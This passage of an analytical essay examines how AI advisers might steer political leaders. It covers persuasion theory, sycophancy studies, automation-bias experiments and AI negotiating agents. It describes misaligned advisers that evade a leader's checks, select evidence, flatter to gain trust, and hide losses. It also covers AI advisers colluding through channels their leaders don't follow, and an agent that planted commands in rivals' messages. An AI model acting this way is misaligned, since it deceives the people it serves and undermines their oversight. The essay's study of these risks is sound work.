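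All of this assumes that she knows α. If she believes it is 0.9 when it is really 0.2, she still works out only 11 per cent of decisions for herself, and her net benefit falls to 0.28, compared with 0.50 if she had no adviser. In principle she would soon notice the mistake, because in a hundred decisions she would check about eleven and find that the adviser preferred something else in about nine of them. But she would get no such warning if the adviser could guess which decisions she would check and recommended her own favourite in those.

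The model also treats each decision as unaffected by earlier ones, so it leaves out the possibility that unused skills fade, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates such a loss in whole institutions. In the simulation, institutions pass a point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These timelines deserve little weight because nobody has measured the rates used to produce them.

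### Persuading without lying

Even a leader who studies the evidence can lose control of the decision if the adviser chooses which evidence to gather. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who chooses which tests to run but must report the results honestly, and a judge who knows why he chose them. The same calculation applies to a leader deciding whether to sign a treaty.

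Suppose the prime minister approves a deal only if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be good for her country, and only 30 per cent of deals like this one are good. The adviser wants approval either way. With no evidence she would reject every deal, and with a perfect test she would approve 30 in 100. So the adviser designs a test that every good deal passes, along with three in seven of the bad ones. Out of 100 deals:

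- all 30 good deals pass;
- 70 × 3/7 = 30 bad deals pass;
- so 60 deals pass, and 30/60, or 50 per cent, of them are good.

A pass raises her estimate from 30 per cent to exactly 50, so she approves all 60. A fail proves that the deal is bad. The adviser has not lied or hidden any results, and she has made no error of reasoning. If she would refuse at exactly 50 per cent, the adviser can let 29 bad deals pass instead of 30 and still get 59 approvals. For a river treaty, the test might be a flood forecast based only on years of ordinary rainfall. Every sound treaty would pass it, but so would some dangerous ones.

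The highest approval rate the adviser can get is the starting probability divided by the leader's threshold, here 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent. If she required 75 per cent certainty, the highest rate would be 40 per cent.

The test doesn't help her, because she is right 70 times in 100 with or without it. Without it she rejects everything, and with it she correctly approves 30 good deals and correctly rejects 40 bad ones. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, prove a general version of this result for a person answering many yes-or-no questions with a misaligned AI adviser that wants her to say yes as often as possible. If the questions are independent, she does no better than she would alone. If they are linked, she may do better, because the adviser's signal about one question can reveal something about another. But the adviser's best strategy still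 leaves her with at least half the errors she would have made alone, so someone who would have got 70 out of 100 right can expect 85 at most.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the adviser can't conceal a result and that the leader knows how it designed the test. Both assumptions probably make the leader safer in the theory than she would be in practice. A real AI adviser could run forty forecasts and report only the three that suit it, and few leaders could tell. On the other hand, the adviser in the theory has to commit to its test before it sees the result. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, argue that a finished AI model makes this kind of commitment, because its weights are fixed when people use it. They expect this to hold less well as AI systems carry more memory between sessions.

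### Menus, wording, paperwork and messages

An adviser can also steer a decision by controlling which proposal is made. The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how much power comes with the right to make the only proposal. Suppose the treaty sets the share of the river's electricity that the country exports. The present share is 10 per cent, and the prime minister would like 40. She will accept anything closer to 40 than 10 is, which means anything between 10 and 70. An adviser that favours 90 proposes 69, and she signs, although she would have chosen 40 if she had known it was available.

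Sometimes the company that built the adviser limits the options it offers. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) gave four language models 20 business dilemmas, such as whether to halt a food factory when contamination is within the legal limit but rising, then added pressure from shareholders, competitors or looming bankruptcy. Before Meta's Llama was trained in values such as safety and honesty, it gave up its cautious recommendation in 67 per cent of the cases where it had started with one. After the training it did so in 9 per cent. The figure was 25 per cent for a model from OpenAI and 2 per cent for one from Anthropic. Training also changed whose interests Llama ranked first. It put shareholders first in 28 per cent of its rankings, down from 69, and customers first in 42 per cent, up from 8.

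These were small models, and newer ones have surpassed them. Many people would also want a factory's adviser to refuse to compromise on contamination. But a firm that buys such a system also gets the vendor's priorities, and its managers may never see the options that the system's training made it unlikely to suggest. The vendor therefore holds some of the real authority, even if the adviser has no aims of its own.

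The wording of options can change which one people choose, even when none is hidden. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose a response to a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble on saving everyone. When other participants read about the same programme as 400 certain deaths, 78 per cent preferred the gamble. An adviser that knew its leader well could choose the wording that produced the answer it favoured.

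Long or difficult material makes it harder for her to look, and in Aghion and Tirole's model, making it twice as hard halves *E*. The adviser has some control over this, since it decides how much to write and how clearly. Aghion and Tirole work out when a subordinate gains by making the boss's investigation easier. In the simple case here, the adviser gains if α is greater than *e*. With α at 0.9, an adviser that knows the answer half the time gains by helping her look, because she may find a good treaty when it can't. If it knows 99 per cent of the time, it gains by making it harder for her to look, because it rarely needs her knowledge and she may overrule it. So an adviser can lose its reason to be open by becoming more capable, even if its aims don't change. The result applies only to advisers that have a stake in the outcome, and an AI system might have none.

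Even a willing adviser can produce more than anyone can check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that system designers will have to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a person's approval is substantive only if they can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. The same paper notes that adding explanations or confidence scores has not reliably improved how well people and AI perform together.

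Even a diligent leader can lose control of a negotiation if her adviser controls communication with the other side. If the prime minister's adviser reports that the neighbour will walk out rather than accept 40 per cent, none of the forecasts she can read will show whether that is true. The neighbour knows her wishes only as the adviser has presented them. Each government could sincerely believe that the final terms are the best the other would accept, even though neither has refused terms more favourable to the other. This is an inference from how such talks work, and it weakens as soon as the two leaders speak to each other directly.

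### When rival advisers help

Suppose a second adviser has the opposite aim and wants her to reject as many deals as possible. Of the 60 deals that the test let through, 30 are good, and the second adviser can pick one of those 30 and prove that it is good. She approves that one, but only 29 of the other 59 are good, or 49 per cent, so she rejects them all. The first adviser now does better with a more accurate test, and the two keep adding evidence until she knows which deals are good.

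This works because the advisers want opposite things and each can test whatever it likes. Two advisers that both want approval would leave the original test alone, and a rival with no access to the river data couldn't prove anything about the deal. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that whether competition brings out more information depends on which signals each side can send. In an experiment with the same title, Wu and Ye (2021) found that a single adviser behaved much as the theory predicts, using a noisy test whose suggestions people followed. Two competing advisers together revealed more, but far from everything.

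The condition most relevant to AI comes from Collina and colleagues. They show that a user can be served well even if every adviser is misaligned, as long as some weighted mix of the advisers' aims comes close to the user's. They imagine a doctor who consults several AI systems, each of which aims to help the patient but also favours one company's drugs. A company can gain a prescription only if another loses it, so the biases cancel out when the aims are combined. If the doctor tries all the systems and keeps the best, she does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned one, because any system she rejects could win her back by serving her better.

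Advisers built by rival companies or governments might well have biases that cancel in this way, but consulting more of them won't remove a bias they all share. If every system steers leaders towards relying more on AI, she can't avoid that by choosing the best one.

Collina and colleagues tested the idea of a mix with 100 variants of a language-model prompt for rating films. The best weighted mix matched real viewers' ratings with 71 to 75 per cent less error than the best single variant. The plain average did worse than the best single variant, so a leader who gives her advisers equal weight may gain nothing. The researchers call their theory highly stylised. It assumes that the user draws the right conclusions from what she hears and can tell which adviser serves her best, which is much harder for treaties than for films.

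*Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) allows for advisers that each have an incomplete view of the facts. It proves that the person they advise can give them a reason to be truthful by committing to a partly random decision rule. A prime minister who used such a rule to decide on a treaty might struggle to explain the decision to parliament, because it would have been made partly by chance.

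### What a veto is worth, and when to let the adviser decide

The prime minister can always refuse to sign, but how much that protects her depends on what happens if she refuses. She wanted an export share of 40 per cent. With the present share at 10 per cent, she would accept anything below 70, but if it were 35, she would refuse anything above 45. A veto gives the most protection to a leader who can live with things as they are, and the least to one who faces a war or a blackout if she says no.

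A boss can also use a veto to get information. Aghion and Tirole point out that if she fears one disastrous project, she can refuse to approve any proposal until the subordinate proves it isn't the disastrous one. This works only if she can check the proof herself.

Still, Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the boss worse off unless the conflict of aims is extreme. Dessein also finds that a boss should hand over the decision, instead of asking for advice and then deciding, as long as the conflict is not too large compared with her own uncertainty.

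In a standard example, the right level for a reservoir is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the adviser knows it. The adviser wants the water 10 higher than the right level. If the leader lets it decide, the water is always 10 too high. If she asks for the right level instead, she expects the adviser to exaggerate and lowers the figure it gives, so it exaggerates more, until she can learn nothing from an exact figure. She can believe the adviser only if it gives a rough answer, that the right level is below 30 or above 30. She then picks the middle of that range, 15 or 65, and misses by 14.5 on average, so she does better by letting the adviser decide.

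If the adviser wants the water 30 too high, even the rough message is no longer believable. She then does best to ignore the message and choose 50, which misses by 25 on average, whereas delegating would miss by 30.

Other economists have found cases where the leader should keep more control. In Marino's model (*Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, 2007), a veto is better than delegation however far apart the two parties' aims are, provided the threat of refusal stops the adviser from making poor proposals. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a minister who hears a junior official's advice through a senior official with the opposite bias. Over some range of disagreement, the minister gains more from this filtered advice than from delegating.

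The leaders in these models know roughly how far their advisers' aims differ from their own. A minister may know from experience that the navy always asks for too many ships, and can allow for it. With a new AI system, she might not know whether the bias is 1 or 30, or in which direction, and the case for delegating depends on the size of the bias.

### Advisers that agree too much

An adviser can also fail in the opposite way, by having no independent judgment. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, sees a real risk that AI will amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis".

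Human advisers also tell people what they want to hear. *A Theory of Yes Men* (1993), by the economist Canice Prendergast, describes a boss who judges subordinates' reports by comparing them with her own findings. The subordinates then do best by guessing her opinion and repeating it. Companies train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can create the same incentive. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that five leading AI assistants consistently tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had made the chatbot too flattering.

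The harm comes from the leader treating an adviser's repetition of her own view as evidence for it. Suppose the prime minister is 60 per cent sure that a treaty is good, and consults an adviser that she thinks is right 80 per cent of the time. If it agrees with her, she should become 86 per cent sure. If a second adviser that she trusts equally agrees independently, she should become 96 per cent sure. But if both would have agreed with her whatever the facts were, she has learned nothing about the treaty and should still be only 60 per cent sure.

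The decision in this case follows her own view, so her government is not a front. But she acts with far more confidence than she should, and in a crisis that could be more dangerous than following a competent adviser whose aims differ slightly from hers.

Flattery can also help an adviser steer a leader. The more she believes it shares her aims, the less carefully she checks its advice, and an adviser that always repeats her opinions appears to want what she wants. If she has a view on 95 of 100 questions, it could agree with her on those and use the trust it gains to settle the other five. An adviser that only flatters should give opposing leaders opposing answers, as Gemini seems to have done in South Korea, while one with an aim of its own would push them all the same way.

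## What do experiments show about people who decide with AI advice?

People often accept wrong answers from AI systems, though less often when they are good at the task themselves and quickly find out about their mistakes. AI systems can also shift people's political opinions in a single conversation. But experienced players of a negotiation game rejected most of an expert AI adviser's suggestions, and people can trust an adviser without acting on its advice. Most of this evidence comes from students, paid volunteers and game players who used an adviser for minutes or hours, so it applies to a head of government only by analogy.

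### Cadets identifying aircraft

The participants most like future commanders were 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues showed each cadet ten pictures of aircraft and asked whether each plane was friendly or hostile. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to compare the wings and tail with a guide. After most answers, they received a recommendation attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

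For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used 702 members of the public aged 25 or under with some university education. They had all done the same task in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey in nine countries.

*Automation bias* means following a machine's advice when the available evidence shows that it is wrong. To measure it, the researchers used only the easier pictures, in which people could see everything they needed to get the answer right. The results depend on what one counts:

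| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice (summary statistics) | 23% | 14% |
| Changed their answer after advice (comparison of conditions) | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all easier tasks with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of easier tasks where the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The first two rows come from different parts of the paper, and the paper doesn't explain why they differ. In both, cadets changed their answers roughly 60 per cent as often as the public. The third row includes tasks where the AI was right, which offered no wrong advice to follow. The last row leaves those tasks out and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. By that measure, wrong advice changed the public's answer more than one time in six and the cadets' about one time in twelve. These rates may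 be too low, because they seem to include people who had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI agreed with them.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' resistance. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in untimed practice rounds. The public got 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so much of the public's switching may have been sensible. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, although five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also made only 20 of these errors in total. The two surveys were three years apart, and chatbots became common in that time.

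The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The public changed theirs at nearly the same rate under both descriptions, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in ordinary service, but in this experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description. The cadets were responding to a claim about reliability that they could not check, and a vendor could make the same claim about any adviser.

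The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time. That figure is probably far too high, because only a changed answer counted as following advice. A cadet who identified the plane correctly and then heard the AI agree seems to count as having rejected the advice.

### How far advice moves an estimate

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure influence more finely. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*, which *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives as

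weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Suppose the prime minister thinks a dam will cost 200 million and her adviser says 300 million. If she settles on 240 million, she has moved 40 million across a gap of 100 million, so the weight is 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The measure becomes unreliable when the advice is close to her first estimate. If the adviser had said 205 million and she had moved to 210 million, the weight would be 2.

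In experiments that Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published in 2019, people moved their estimates an average of 45% of the way toward advice they thought came from an algorithm, and 30% of the way toward the same advice when they thought it came from other people. Those experiments predate today's chatbots, and recent experiments with chatbots more often measure whether people switch between fixed answers, which gives no comparable figure.

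A high weight can be correct if the adviser is very good. If people weight each estimate by how precise they think it is, a weight of *w* means they treat the adviser as *w*/(1 − *w*) times as precise as themselves. That is about 0.8 times at a weight of 0.45 and nine times at 0.9. Calculating the weight also requires an estimate made before the person sees the advice. The prime minister had no view of her own on most of the treaty's terms before she read the four pages, so nobody could calculate how much they changed her mind.

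### Why people give up a right answer

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the answer that first comes to mind is ten. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles of this type. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to answer some puzzles correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation.

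People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They opened it for slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer 79.8 per cent of the time. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

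Shaw and Nave call it *cognitive surrender* when someone adopts an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from handing over a defined task, as when someone uses a calculator but still does the reasoning. A leader who surrenders in this sense is approving decisions the AI system has made.

The figure of 79.8 per cent exaggerates the chatbot's influence, however. People working alone also got more than half of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer. When the chatbot was wrong, people consulted and followed it on about 42 per cent of puzzles, but accuracy fell by only 14 percentage points. This suggests that roughly a third of the people who followed the wrong advice would otherwise have been right. Trusting the chatbot was also fairly reasonable, since nothing had warned people that it would be wrong half the time. They had much the same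 reason not to check its answers as a leader has not to check a good adviser's.

In the second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They did worse overall, but Shaw and Nave found no clear sign that the time limit made them less able to tell good advice from bad. In the third, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

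Money may not have caused that improvement. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Americans to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference, but people accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct any error they flagged. Their attitudes to AI, recorded a week earlier, predicted their performance better than demographic factors such as age did, and sceptics caught more errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, uses this trial to illustrate how a preference for mental shortcuts leads to automation bias.

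The two results on money are compatible if the effect Shaw and Nave found came mostly from quick feedback, but they always combined feedback with payment and so can't separate the two. If feedback matters most, leaders are at a disadvantage, because theirs can take years to arrive. Rejecting advice also takes them longer than accepting it. The prime minister can sign the treaty in a minute, while sending it back might mean another eleven days of talks.

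People with AI advice also become less willing to admit that they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they have a financial reason to be accurate, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). This could matter more for a leader than for someone answering a quiz, because a leader who realizes she doesn't know something can ask someone else.

Experts doing their own work seem to resist bad advice better. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) covers 560 assessments in which medical specialists used AI to help estimate the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample. In 67 of them, the specialist moved to the AI's side of an important threshold. This corrected an error 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times, or in about 7 per cent of all assessments. Time pressure didn't change the rate of these wrong switches, but it seems to have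 made the errors larger.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI systems that explain their recommendations, is consistent with this. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while the studies that found strong effects mostly used people with little knowledge of the task or stake in it. That is a good reason not to apply the puzzle results directly to leaders. But the river treaty requires expertise in both politics and hydrology, and a prime minister, though an expert in politics, is probably a beginner in hydrology.

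### Opinions, values and personal decisions

A decision on a treaty also depends on what the leader wants, which researchers can't mark right or wrong. The closest evidence comes from trials of political persuasion. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest, in which 19 AI models argued for positions on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51 per cent, and better instructions by as much as 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. For one model, more than a third of the effect remained a month later. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

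Opinions about candidates are harder to move, at least in the United States. Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar trials in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

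These trials measured what volunteers said they thought after a short conversation, often on issues they may have cared little about. A minister has firmer opinions and hears from people who disagree, but she might talk to her adviser every day for years. A shift of 16 points could turn a doubtful minister into a supporter but leave a firm opponent opposed. When researchers instruct AI models to mislead people, the models can generally steer some of them towards worse choices.

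An adviser can also win trust without clearly changing what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others were told they might win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. One group discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another discussed it with a fellow participant, and a third got no advice. People rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and those differences could be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out that the chatbot lowered donations by as much as £10.

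The chatbot may have had little effect because it mostly went along with people's plans. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, when it suggested a figure, it suggested £36.70 on average, close to the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. It explicitly or implicitly endorsed the person's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. The models in the persuasion trials had a position to argue for, while this one had only been asked to give advice. An AI adviser's influence on a leader may therefore depend more on whether it has a position to argue for than on how much she trusts it.

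Outside the laboratory, people bring their own problems to AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers used AI classifiers to look for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs or take over their moral judgments or value-laden decisions. It is close to shaping when an adviser takes over people's moral judgments, and close to ratification when people let it make decisions that depend on their values.

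Severe cases of each kind were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5 per cent of those about society and culture, and under 1 per cent of those about software. Some people repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent its words unchanged. A few later regretted such messages, saying things like "it wasn't me".

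Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least a moderate risk. Training models on such ratings could therefore encourage these conversations as well as flattery. Between late 2024 and late 2025, these risks became more common in conversations that users had rated, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't establish why. Different users may have started giving feedback.

The study mostly measured the potential for harm. It counted actual harm only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as regret or action on a false belief, so it might miss a leader who happily approved everything Claude suggested. It also examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't track one person's reliance on Claude over several months.

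### Advice in a negotiation game

The board game Diplomacy more closely resembles the prime minister's talks with her neighbour. Seven players each run a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time, so they need allies but can't be sure of them. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an AI system that negotiates and plays at a very high level. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned Cicero into an adviser for 41 people over twelve games of about three hours each. On each turn, a player received suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither, chosen at random.

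Experienced players accepted 6.4 per cent of the suggested moves and 3.4 per cent of the messages. First-time players accepted 32.6 and 6.3 per cent. In one game the player running Italy had captured Warsaw from Russia, and Russia asked for an explanation. The adviser suggested feigning ignorance. The player instead asked Turkey for military support and kept the city.

These acceptance rates understate the adviser's influence. It revised its suggestions each time a player sent a message, so many of the rejected ones may have been out of date. Players also reworded its messages. One player changed its suggested "bounce in Galicia again?" to "Do you want to bounce in Galicia again?" Beginners' first choice of moves overlapped with the advice by 80 per cent on average, and their final choice by about 10 percentage points less. That overlap doesn't show who was deciding either, since a beginner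 may have copied the adviser or had the same idea independently.

The advice helped only slightly on average. Players did best with advice on both moves and messages, and a little worse than average with no advice or with advice on messages alone. The benefit was clearer for beginners. In five games where they received both types of advice, they were knocked out only once and finished the other four with more territory than they started with. Copies of Cicero won eight of the twelve games, but this is less impressive given that they seem to have held about half the seats.

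Experienced negotiators kept making their own plans, which is encouraging. But Gu and colleagues suspect that the advice often suited Cicero's plans better than the player's, and the system couldn't account for a broad aim such as staying allied with Germany. A newer adviser could ask about such aims, and players might then accept more of its suggestions. People also play Diplomacy because they enjoy the scheming, which gives them a reason to do it themselves that a prime minister negotiating electricity prices may not have.

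### From hours of advice to years of reliance

Longer reliance could make leaders either better or worse at catching bad advice. A minister who works with the same system for two years might learn where it tends to go wrong, as people did within minutes when Shaw and Nave gave them feedback. She might also lose the ability to judge for herself, as the Polish colonoscopy results suggest. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, gives some reason to expect leaders to get worse. It found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Participants whose chatbot was wrong half the time may therefore have been more alert than a minister whose adviser has been right for two years.

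Leaders also rarely decide alone. Staff may notice a mistake that their minister misses, unless they prepared her briefing with the same AI system. Opposition parties want to find and publicise bad decisions, while foreign rivals may prefer to keep quiet and benefit from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that automation bias varies with how accountable people are for their decisions, and leaders are more publicly accountable than volunteers in experiments. But if voters or colleagues mainly punish a leader for overruling expert advice that turns out to be right, accountability could make her defer more.

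In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer, such as which aircraft was hostile or what the ball cost, so they could give people wrong advice and count how often they followed it. The hardest difference to close is that nobody knows the right answer for the river treaty. If the adviser recommended poor terms and the prime minister accepted them, the result might look exactly as it would if the advice had been good.

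## Does a human faction keep any bargaining power when AI systems negotiate for it?

A human faction keeps bargaining power as long as other parties need something from it and its leaders can choose whether to provide it. An AI system that negotiates loyally for them can use that power to get better deals. A system that pursues other aims, or strikes its own bargain with the other side's system, can leave the faction with no bargaining power, even if the faction keeps all its land, money and votes. Experiments show directly that weaker AI agents get worse deals for the people they represent, and that these people may not notice. The evidence that advisers might deal with each other secretly is indirect and comes from games and software tasks.

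### What happens when AI agents bargain for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how, in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let copies of Claude sell their unwanted belongings to one another. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what price and in what style. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the office's messaging system without asking their humans for approval. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

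Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the same market. In two of them, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. When the same item sold once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

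The people who lost out hardly noticed. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the average Opus deal 4.05 and the average Haiku deal 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. They could also compare the results of all four markets side by side, which a minister judging a single treaty could not do. But a few dollars on second-hand goods are easy to overlook, and 28 people are too few to show that nobody could tell the difference.

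*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps when nine models bargained over real electronics, vehicles and property. A weak model selling to a strong one received 9.5 per cent less on average than the strong model did when selling to a copy of itself, and 14 per cent less in the worst pairing. A weak buyer paid about 2 per cent more. Expensive property dominates these averages, since the typical payment was over $1.4 million. Some agents also disobeyed their instructions. As a buyer, the small model Qwen2.5-7B agreed to prices above its budget in about 12 per cent of cases. Agents with larger budgets tended to haggle less, although they were still told to get the lowest price.

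Those models are old, but newer ones still differ in how well they bargain. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) scores 18 models on how much of the available price range they keep when haggling with simulated suppliers. An agent that accepts every opening quote scores 0.50. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.811, and the worst, Kimi K2.6, scored 0.596.

But a more capable agent doesn't always get more for its own side. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that in a supply-chain game with a large profit to divide, GPT-5.2 earned the buyer $2,059 per deal, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini earned $3,349. GPT-5.2 tended to split the profit more evenly. Some buyers might want that, perhaps to keep a good supplier, but a government that assumed a better model would bargain harder for it could be disappointed. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) suggests one reason is that developers mostly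 train and test AI agents to help whoever they are talking to, and seldom to defend the person they represent against the other party.

### What instructions can change

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices or sales. Instructions mattered much more in a competition run from MIT. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the agents differed only in their instructions. They held about 120,000 negotiations over the sale of a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. The entrants could test and revise their instructions for days, which may explain why these had more effect than instructions drawn from a short interview in Project Deal.

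Agents instructed to be friendly reached agreement more often than those instructed to be assertive, but got less out of each agreement. The best agent overall prepared at length before it said anything, working out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities, and it kept this analysis from its opponents. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations and ranked near the top both for the value it claimed and for how satisfied the other side was.

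The agent that claimed the most value planted commands in its messages that got opposing agents to reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed for better terms. The opposing agents rated it worse than almost any other agent, so in this case the AI agents on the losing side did notice. But if the prime minister's adviser lost a negotiation this way, the prime minister would know only if the adviser told her, and an adviser trying to keep its job might not.

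### When would rival advisers deal with each other?

Suppose the prime minister's adviser and her neighbour's adviser both want something neither government wants, such as longer contracts for themselves and wider access to ministries. During their eleven days of talks, they could agree to write it into the treaty, and each could tell its own leader that the other side had insisted. They would need a reason to cooperate, a channel their leaders don't follow, and some assurance that each would keep its word.

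Two AI factions can prefer such a deal to fighting even if each opposes everything the other plans to do. Suppose they are competing for resources worth 100, and a fight would destroy 20. If each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, each expects 40 from fighting but would get 50 from an even split.

A shared model could also give advisers a reason to cooperate. Suppose two agents face the same prisoner's dilemma as the governments that were deciding whether to delegate. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. An agent that thinks the other's choice is independent of its own should defect. But if it believes, with probability *p*, that the other will make the same choice as it does, cooperating is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and defecting is worth 3*p* + 6(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better when *p* is above two-thirds.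 Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since neither agent's choice causes the other's.

Many AI models seem to cooperate when told that their opponent is similar enough to them. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, put nine models in a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar their opponent was to them, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, switching over fully somewhere between 60 and 80. The other three did not follow this pattern, and one of them, a small GPT model, defected at every level. The models that cooperated mostly reasoned that cooperating was best for their own score. Some models responded to a similarity score even when it was random noise, which suggests that a hostile agent could win cooperation by pretending to be similar.

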